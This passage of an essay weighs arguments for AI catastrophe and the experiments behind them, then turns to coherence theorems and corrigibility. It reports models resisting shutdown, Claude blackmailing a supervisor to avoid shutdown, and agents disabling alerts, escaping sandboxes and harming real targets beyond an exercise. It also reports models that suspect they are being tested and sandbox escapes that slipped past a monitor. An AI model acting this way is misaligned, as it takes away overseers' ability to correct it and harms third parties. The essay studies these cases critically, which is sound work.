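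They did not claim that their instructions would work in other settings, and they acknowledged that a larger sample might contain some resistance. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). They had also tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than their own instructions. The three models they tested did not include Grok 4, the model on which clarification had worked worst.

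The two researchers considered the behavior dangerous but classed it as accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI that fits this category. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover notifications from a monitoring system and disabled the security alerts.

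### A drive to survive or a task to finish

One reader objected that the DeepMind results fit instrumental convergence, which never required an instinct for survival. A model that interferes with a shutdown script to finish some math problems seems to be acting just like Omohundro's chess robot. On this view, the clearer instructions worked because current models care more about following explicit instructions than about finishing the task, and developers can't write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut.

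One of the investigators replied by separating two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, although instructions may override this tendency. Instruction following and the narrow kind explain everything in the experiment, so the investigator no longer counted it as evidence for the general kind. The objector rejected the division, arguing that shutdown is bad for nearly every task and that a model only has to notice this in more situations for the narrow kind to become general.

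The Palisade team largely agrees with DeepMind about the cause. It never attributed the behavior to a wish to survive, and it also thinks that a push to complete the task explains much of it. So the follow-up undercuts only the inference from resistance to a survival drive. The inference to claim 2 still holds, since future agents will also have tasks that shutdown would interrupt. Claim 3 is harder to infer from the experiment. If the narrow kind is the only kind, a clear order to stop should work, and somebody trying to prevent a catastrophe would presumably give one.

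Telling the two kinds apart would take a different experiment. Researchers could train a goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, so that a request to shut down conflicts with no other instruction, and then see whether the model resists. Schlatter and colleagues used a single task, but instrumental convergence is a thesis about a wide range of goals. To test it directly, researchers would also have to give the same model many unrelated goals and count how many led it to seek the same means.

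### The blackmail scenario

In a better-known experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to such reports, reprints Anthropic's summary. In it, Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things of this sort, and that there were no known cases in real use at that time.

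Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, so the experiment shows that a model can arrive at such a plan and act on it, but it can't show how often this would happen outside the laboratory. The researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Similarly, a crash test shows what happens to a car that hits a concrete wall at high speed, but it can't be used to estimate how often drivers hit walls.

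### The comparison with ape language

The sharpest criticism of this research comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025). They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the risk of scheming seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that the research repeats the mistakes of the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan, and many researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs in which he repeatedly asked for an orange.

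Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on striking anecdotes in work on AI. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not use the web.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a control condition, a comparison that would reveal a more ordinary explanation. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did, as we would expect of a model that follows instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack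 also included unexpected moves that might be meant to confuse the opponent, and these may just be bad moves.

Their most interesting objection is that the shutdown studies measure how a model handles a conflict in its prompt. A model told both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut down will waver between the two. A model told to recommend dessert A, but also told that dessert B is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They argue that the shutdown results seem menacing because of the story around the conflict.

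The DeepMind study partly answers this, because it included the controls that Summerfield and colleagues were asking for, and the results supported their view. But the dessert example leaves out that a model that overwrites a shutdown command removes the means of correcting it, whereas a manager can still correct a waiter who recommends the wrong dessert. That difference would matter even if the model were only confused about its instructions.

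Summerfield and colleagues also criticize these papers for saying that models "pretend" and "understand that they are scheming". They compare a model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor violent, and it doesn't help us predict what the actor will do at home. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's character from a role it plays. It is less useful to someone who has connected a model to a working email account, because a model that plays a blackmailer there will send real threats.

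Palisade's researchers concede that an existence result shows only that something can happen, and that it is hard to go from there to explaining when and why it does. They add that readers should ask how hard the experimenters searched. With enough attempts, experimenters can find a prompt that produces almost any simple behavior, so a result that took thousands of attempts means much less than one that appeared immediately. They say the shutdown result came from about the second thing they tried.

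### What an existence result can support

Even a contrived case can refute a universal claim. Some people have argued that a machine will not resist being switched off because evolution never gave it a will to live. The shutdown experiment is a counterexample, and the DeepMind explanation strengthens it. If the models interfered with the shutdown without a drive to survive, then resistance does not depend on such a drive.

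The result also agrees with a prediction that Omohundro published in 2008, long before any system existed that could test it. Agreement with an advance prediction is stronger evidence when the outcome would otherwise have been surprising. The blackmail result is weaker evidence than it looks, because imitation would also lead us to expect blackmail. Language models learn from human writing, including stories of people who scheme to protect themselves, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that models may well copy such strategies. Imitation is a less natural explanation for tampering with a script to finish a set of math problems. Even so, Omohundro's prediction was about sufficiently advanced systems that were not carefully designed, and a few cases in 2025 could agree with it without showing what most such systems will do.

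Thorstad gives four reasons why the study by Schlatter and colleagues should not persuade us of claim 3:

- The task involved no catastrophe, or indeed any significant harm.
- It was one study of one task, and philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from that.
- The problem lay largely with one model of the thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky. Most of the results for the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance.
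- Further clarification, as in the DeepMind study, can weaken the results.

The point about harm is the strongest, because it applies directly to the step from claim 2 to claim 3. A model that ignores a shutdown message during a math quiz may still obey one when lives depend on it. The point about Grok 4 is weaker than it sounds, because it describes the results after researchers had told the models to comply. Before that, the three most capable models all resisted in the great majority of runs, and those three should get extra weight in a forecast about more capable systems. The DeepMind results don't remove the exception, since they come from other models. Still, claim 3 is that resistance is *likely*, and if the evidence for that was thin to begin with, four reasons to doubt it are enough to undermine the argument, though they give us little reason to think the claim false.

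A model that resists may not succeed. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to do something from its capability to do it, and danger requires both. AISI measured something close to capability in late 2026, when it had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most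 complicated actions. The researchers asked the models to escape, so the figures do not show that a model would try to escape unprompted.

### Models that suspect a test

Generalizing from any of these experiments requires assuming that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In the DeepMind study, Gemini reasoned that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply. The figure was 89 percent for failures that followed an advance warning. The model may have thought it was playing a game and tried to win.

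Suspicion of this kind has become very common. In AISI's December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

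Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose a dangerous model would fail a certain test 90 percent of the time if it did not suspect it was being tested, and a safe model would fail 1 percent of the time. A pass is then 9.9 times as likely from the safe model (99 percent) as from the dangerous one (10 percent), so it is good evidence of safety. Now suppose the dangerous model recognizes the test in 90 percent of runs and always behaves well when it does. It will then pass 91 percent of the time, so a pass is only about 1.09 times as likely from the safe model and is almost no evidence of safety.

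Suspicion also weakens alarming results as evidence. Without it, the dangerous model is 90 times as likely to fail as the safe one. But if the safe model treats the scenario as a game in half the runs, and breaks the rules whenever it does, it will fail about half the time. The dangerous model is then only 1.8 times as likely to fail.

Which of the two effects is larger in practice depends on the model and the test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, but in only 5 to 24 percent of the real cases. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting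 warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its material. In the second case, a warning presumably looked like a trap.

Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help compare models even when it gives the wrong rate for each.

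How often a model suspects it is being tested is not a measure of how much that suspicion changes its behavior. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic inspected the model's internal workings and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without that information, a reader doesn't know whether to adjust the audit's results up or down and can only trust them less.

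An accident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that researchers can't discount a model's bad behavior just because the model called the situation unreal in its reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

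Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the original incident, the model often claimed in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

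The incident partly addresses Thorstad's complaint that the shutdown experiment involved no significant harm. It also makes the comparison with an actor less reassuring, because the targets were real. But Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of the exercise to pursue its task, not to avoid shutdown. This is closer to what the models did with the math problems than to a general drive for survival or power.

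## Revising an argument after a counterexample

People usually revise an argument rather than abandon it when they meet a good counterexample. Readers need a way to tell whether a revision improves the argument or only protects it from criticism.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied such changes in mathematics. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) imagines a class discussing a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. A student then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4 instead of 2.

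The class could give up the formula, which Lakatos calls surrender. Otherwise it has three main options:

- **Deny that the case counts.** Someone can redefine "polyhedron" as a single connected surface, so that the hollow cube is no longer one polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring.
- **Restrict the claim.** The formula could exclude solids with hollows, or cover only convex solids, which have no dents or holes. Lakatos calls this exception-barring.
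- **Find the faulty premise and write it in as a condition.** The proof fails for the hollow cube because the surface that remains after removing a face can't be stretched flat. The revised formula covers only polyhedra for which that step works. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation.

Excluding solids with hollows rules out the hollow cube but not a picture frame, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces and so gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 instead of 2. The condition taken from the proof excludes both, even if its author had never thought of picture frames. Restricting the claim to convex solids is safe but excludes too much, because the formula also holds for some solids that are not convex, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

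An informal argument has no proof to inspect, so finding the faulty premise takes more judgement. Three questions help in assessing a revision:

1. Is there a reason for the change apart from saving the conclusion?
2. What would now count against the revised claim?
3. Does it still support what people used the original for?

*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a passage in which Lakatos tells mathematicians to recheck the accepted consequences of a refuted conjecture. Turner's rereading of his power-seeking theorem likewise raises the question of whether conclusions already drawn from it still hold, since he kept the proof but changed which agents it is about.

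### The argument from exploitation

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. The definition uses utility rather than money because people and machines may care about other things.

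Many writers on AI safety have generalized Omohundro's example of the traveler who goes in circles between cities into what they call a coherence argument:

1. An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have chosen.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such plans.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

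In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supported the first premise by citing "a large family of coherence theorems". Many writers then add that agents of this kind will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

The best known of the theorems comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

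| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, a small enough risk of C is worth taking for the chance of A, and a large enough risk is not. |

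### Whether the conclusion is empty

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) argues that step 3 of the coherence argument rules out no behavior. For an agent that follows any rule at all, he defines a utility function that awards 1 point whenever the agent does what its rule prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points otherwise. The agent gets the highest possible score, whatever its rule is.

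Bales gives an example in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Despite appearing exploited, the agent could be getting what it wants every time if it values a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. An agent that maximizes expected utility could therefore lose pennies forever, or do nothing and let people switch it off.

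Shah argued only against inferring goal-directed behavior from intelligence. He treated the idea that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument.

Defenders reply that no ordinary training process would produce an agent that values going in circles, because developers reward results and a strategy that wastes resources gets worse results. This is a good reply, but it adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes and not just about its own sequence of actions. In Lakatos's terms, the defenders have found the faulty premise and made it an explicit condition. The condition has independent support, since developers do train agents on outcomes. However, the prediction of dangerous behavior now depends mostly on what training teaches an agent to care about, which the theorems don't cover.

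Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that pressure towards coherence also pushes agents towards goal-directed behavior, meaning consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* combines this idea with Shah's point that any history of behavior is compatible with coherence. One critic thought that making the argument probabilistic missed the main problem, because if every agent counts as maximizing some utility function, learning that an agent probably does so is no more informative than learning that it certainly does.

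### Whether there are any coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked premise 1 instead. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley reviewed the results that people cite for this premise and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relates the four conditions to expected utility, but does not involve losing money or choosing worse plans. The complete class theorem does concern worse plans, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

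Other results are about beliefs. An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how large this loss can be when a system's current prediction disagrees with the prediction it expects to make after learning more. If D measures the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, a bettor can take up to D / (1 + D) of the system's initial wealth. For example, a disagreement of 0.25 allows a sure loss of 20 percent. However, consistent beliefs do not guarantee that an agent's preferences satisfy any of the four conditions.

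Thornley's counterexample to premise 1 is an agent with incomplete preferences. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

Thornley replies that an agent with a gap can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that starts with the egg and a dollar might otherwise swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Under the policy, it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It never has to act against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy works in general,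 as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

The gap also matters for the other conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four conditions in a 2022 book with arguments about exploitation, but Thornley points out that he assumes completeness when defending the other three.

Some readers thought Thornley's title went too far, and one commenter proved a small theorem in reply. Suppose an agent would pay to move from situation 1 to situation 2, and from 2 to 3. If nobody can profit by leading it in a circle, it will return from 3 to 1 only if it is paid. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than the full set of conditions. The commenter then agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem.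 The two still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left out assumptions, as people often do when they describe a theorem in English.

The dispute over the definition is like the class's dispute over the word "polyhedron". Settling it would not show whether advanced AI will have preferential gaps. Thornley's objection to the *argument* applies either way, because the argument assumes completeness and someone has to defend that assumption.

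### Which version survives

In a paper later published in *Philosophical Studies*, Bales examines the whole argument and looks for a weaker version of each premise. Bales suspects that exploitation does give an agent reason to have complete preferences, at least when the aim is only to model its behavior, but finds no such reason for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10 percent, 0.01 percent or smaller. That may be odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

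Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every kind of exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards seem to cope anyway. To exploit one, an outsider would have to know its preferences and have the right things to trade. Fraud is usually easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against it.

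Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation for any agent with a detailed picture of the world, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the theory. It is also unclear whether intelligence makes an agent more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions.

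The surviving claim is that competition and training will tend to push AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximizers than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often and where mistakes have serious consequences. To predict anything from this, we need separate evidence about what the systems value. A reader of *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* suggested that an observer who can't exploit an AI may do well to model it as a utility maximizer, but admitted that this reasoning is a little circular.

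The revision does well on the first question, because people had reasons to expect selection against waste before Thornley or Bales wrote. It also has an answer to the second, since capable systems that kept wasting large amounts of resources in common situations would count against it. Researchers have begun to measure language models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, mainly relies on asking models which of two outcomes they prefer. But to tell a gap in preferences from indifference, an experimenter also has to make one outcome slightly better and see whether the answer changes.

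The revised argument does worse on the third question. The original appeared to show that capability alone leads to dangerous behavior, and the revised version can't show that. It can still support the narrower conclusion that an agent which already has far-reaching goals will pursue them more consistently as it improves.

Lakatos also noticed that a counterexample can start a new field of inquiry. Something like this has happened with preferential gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safe AI. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in its title violate continuity.

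### Dropping the premise of a sudden takeoff

Early arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, including those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often relied on the premise that a single system would improve from modest abilities to far beyond human ones before anyone could react. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized this premise and several related ones in a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. If AI improves gradually, people will probably see weaker versions of a problem before they face the dangerous version.

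Garfinkel also questioned treating an AI's capabilities and its goals as separate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a highly capable agent to have almost any goal, but developers shape both in the same process. A household robot that cared only about removing dust would break too many things to be useful, so its makers would have to improve its goals to sell it. Another objection, like the one about bridge designs, was that what most possible goals are like is a poor guide to the goals developers will produce. Garfinkel did not conclude that the risk was negligible, and still thought more people should work on it.

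Defenders replied that the classic arguments were incomplete rather than wrong. On this view, the arguments were meant to show that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and anyone predicting a catastrophe had to add premises about how people would build AI. This is a fair reading of the orthogonality thesis. But many readers had taken the arguments as a reason to expect disaster by default, and the arguments can't support that expectation without the missing premises.

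Later arguments for AI risk no longer rely on a sudden takeoff. None of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument, for example, is about how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, address slow progress with an analogy to dragons. If you try to enslave hostile dragons, it hardly matters how fast they grow up, because they will roast you once they are fully grown.

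Removing a premise makes an argument easier to accept, but another premise may then have to explain what it explained. A sudden takeoff explained why nobody would correct the dangerous system in time and why one system could defeat everyone else. Without it, a defender needs other explanations for both. Bostrom's treacherous turn could explain the first, since people would see nothing to correct in an AI that hides its goals. The second depends on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking by some systems will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, so it is fair to ask for more evidence for that premise than when the argument included a sudden takeoff.

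### A conclusion that outlives its first arguments

Some people are suspicious when a conclusion stays the same while the arguments for it change. The suspicion is reasonable if the conclusion's supporters would have found some argument whatever the facts were. The existence of a new argument is then weak evidence for the conclusion, although the argument's premises may still be true and a reader can check them.

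A conclusion can be worth keeping even after an argument for it fails. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them. His conclusion also had support that did not depend on those forces, such as matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and geologists found a better mechanism in the 1960s. In 2020 the case for an AI catastrophe had much less evidence of this kind, because the systems it was about did not exist.

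It therefore makes sense to subtract the old argument's support before adding the new one's. Suppose you thought a catastrophe had a 5 percent chance, and an argument from sudden takeoff raised your estimate to 30 percent. If that argument turns out to give no support, your estimate should return to 5 percent. A new argument that multiplies the odds by four would then raise it to about 17 percent (odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19). Someone who stays at 30 percent has not taken the criticism into account, unless the new argument is as strong as the old one seemed. You also risk counting the same support twice, because the early and later arguments both use instrumental convergence. A good objection to that thesis weakens both.

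### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book's central claim is that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendly behavior of today's chatbots as almost no evidence about the chatbots' preferences.

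They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, and many motives would lead someone to share food, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence in an online appendix, including cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is human, not alien. They add that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They expect this to continue because there is a long middle ground between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, falls in that middle ground because it would be hard to shut down but can't easily conquer humanity.

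Defenders of the book reply that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. This is correct, but it justifies uncertainty rather than the book's confident title. They also argue that a theory makes distinctive predictions only in comparison with a rival. If one person expects friendly chatbots followed by disaster, and another expects friendly chatbots followed by safety, the friendliness of today's chatbots doesn't favor either view, and the optimist's theory is as hard to test as the pessimist's. A reader of Barnett and colleagues also objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Others argued that "alien" is a distraction, since a superintelligence with selfish human preferences could be dangerous too.

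The comparison with a rival is the best of these answers, but if blackmail by a model supports the theory, the absence of such behavior still has to count against it to some degree. If serious misbehavior in a set of tests is 90 percent likely under the theory and 60 percent likely under its rival, then observing it favors the theory by only 1.5 to 1, while its absence would favor the rival by 4 to 1. Anyone who cites the appendix as support should therefore be willing to say what result would have been reassuring.

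One weakness of the cookie comparison is that we know much more about what coworkers are like and how they came to be that way than about what training does to a neural network's motives. Developers also train chatbots specifically to seem friendly, so friendliness is weaker evidence in a chatbot than in a person.

Later events have not settled the dispute. In 2026, SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reported on agents that had attacked a real company. Believers in alien preferences can count the attack as a warning, but Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, was a plausible future risk. To learn more from the next incident, both sides would have to write down beforehand how often they expect such incidents and whether more capable systems will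 cause them more or less often.

### Repair by language models

An argument can also become hard to refute by accumulating exceptions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as *friend*, *game* and *to lie*. One language model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. In the longest runs, models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds.

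Claude Opus 4.5 judged that the definitions improved a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples it judged valid fell from 48 percent to 9 percent, so most of the later repairs fixed problems that didn't exist. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference. Drucker and Mahowald had told the models not to merely list exceptions, but the longer definitions became increasingly list-like, which resembles what Lakatos called exception-barring.

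The model judge also accepted too many counterexamples. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from runs in which Opus 4.5 played both parts. On average they accepted 32 percent, while the judge accepted 60 percent. All five people and the judge accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". But four of the five people rejected children's make-believe, which Opus 4.5 offered as a game without fixed rules, while the judge accepted it.

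The gap between people and the judge is a good reason to check a counterexample before repairing the argument, especially now that AI systems can produce objections faster than anyone can read them. In AI safety too, a growing list of exceptions suggests that nobody has found the premise that keeps failing.

The finding that accuracy stayed flat applies less well to arguments about AI. It depends on the same judge that accepted too many counterexamples, and Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game for comparison. They note that philosophers seem to improve their definitions over longer periods. Developers have also released more capable models since the experiment. The players were repairing definitions, which they could test only against intuitions about ordinary words, whereas someone repairing an argument about AI can examine each premise separately and test some premises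 by experiment.

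## Testing the claim that corrigibility is hard

Since 2015, researchers have tested the claim that corrigibility is hard through repeated rounds of proposal, counterexample and revision. The claim means that nobody will easily find a way to build a capable, useful agent that accepts correction and shutdown. Two arguments support it, and either could fail without the other. The argument from instrumental convergence is that survival helps with most goals, so capable agents will tend to resist shutdown. The argument from failed attempts is that people have been trying to design a corrigible agent for more than a decade and every design has had serious flaws, so a good one is probably hard to find.

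### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad writes out the argument from instrumental convergence, here slightly condensed:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. Therefore, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is likely to pursue self-preservation.
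3. Therefore, for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

The step from premise 1 to statement 2 goes from goal realization to goal pursuit. Thorstad had already questioned that step because an agent's other goals may outweigh the gain. Suppose an assistant values finishing a report at 10 points and respecting its user's wishes at 30. Staying on helps it finish the report, so premise 1 is true of that goal. If the user asks it to shut down halfway through, it gains 10 points by resisting and 30 by complying, so it complies. Reaching statement 2 requires a stronger premise, that self-preservation serves a wide range of *whole sets* of goals, and a rule for how agents balance conflicting goals.

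Like claim 2 of the Empirical Argument, statement 3 is too weak to support the case for catastrophe, which requires agents that resist shutdown even when the stakes are enormous. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including any that involve serving customers or pleasing users. The argument therefore has to assume that agents don't value human welfare or wishes for their own sake, or that their other goals often outweigh a catastrophe. Training may produce agents like that, but instrumental convergence gives no reason to think so.

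Even with Thorstad's additions, the argument would have another gap. Statement 3 is about what agents do if nobody designs them to do otherwise. A car parked on a slope rolls down by default, but it isn't hard to fit a handbrake. To show that corrigibility is *hard*, a defender has to show that the obvious remedies fail, so the case depends largely on the argument from failed attempts.

### A score for shutting down

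Soares and colleagues required four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

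They studied these requirements in a tiny model. An agent takes one action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes one more action. The agent has a normal utility function for its task and another that rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses the shutdown function if the programmers press the button and the normal function otherwise.

This design goes wrong whenever one score is higher than the other. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its task and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 point, it expects 9, so it does. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 points reverses the incentive. The agent now expects 15 points if it leaves the button alone and 20 if the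 button is certain to be pressed, so an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful to scare the programmers into pressing it. Setting both scores to 10 removes the incentive only until the agent's prospects change. If it then won the lottery, it would expect more from its task and have an incentive to keep running.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference that keeps the scores equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the shutdown score includes a correction that depends on the agent's first action, *a*:

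correction(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

E is the expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. They also proved that it won't try to make a press more or less likely if doing so would even slightly lower the score it expects without a press.

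But the correction sets the value of every first action to what the agent expects from its task *if nobody presses the button*, so the agent ignores anything that matters only after a press. For example, an agent starting a construction project might have to write the software for some heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be if they kept running, so it violates requirement 4.

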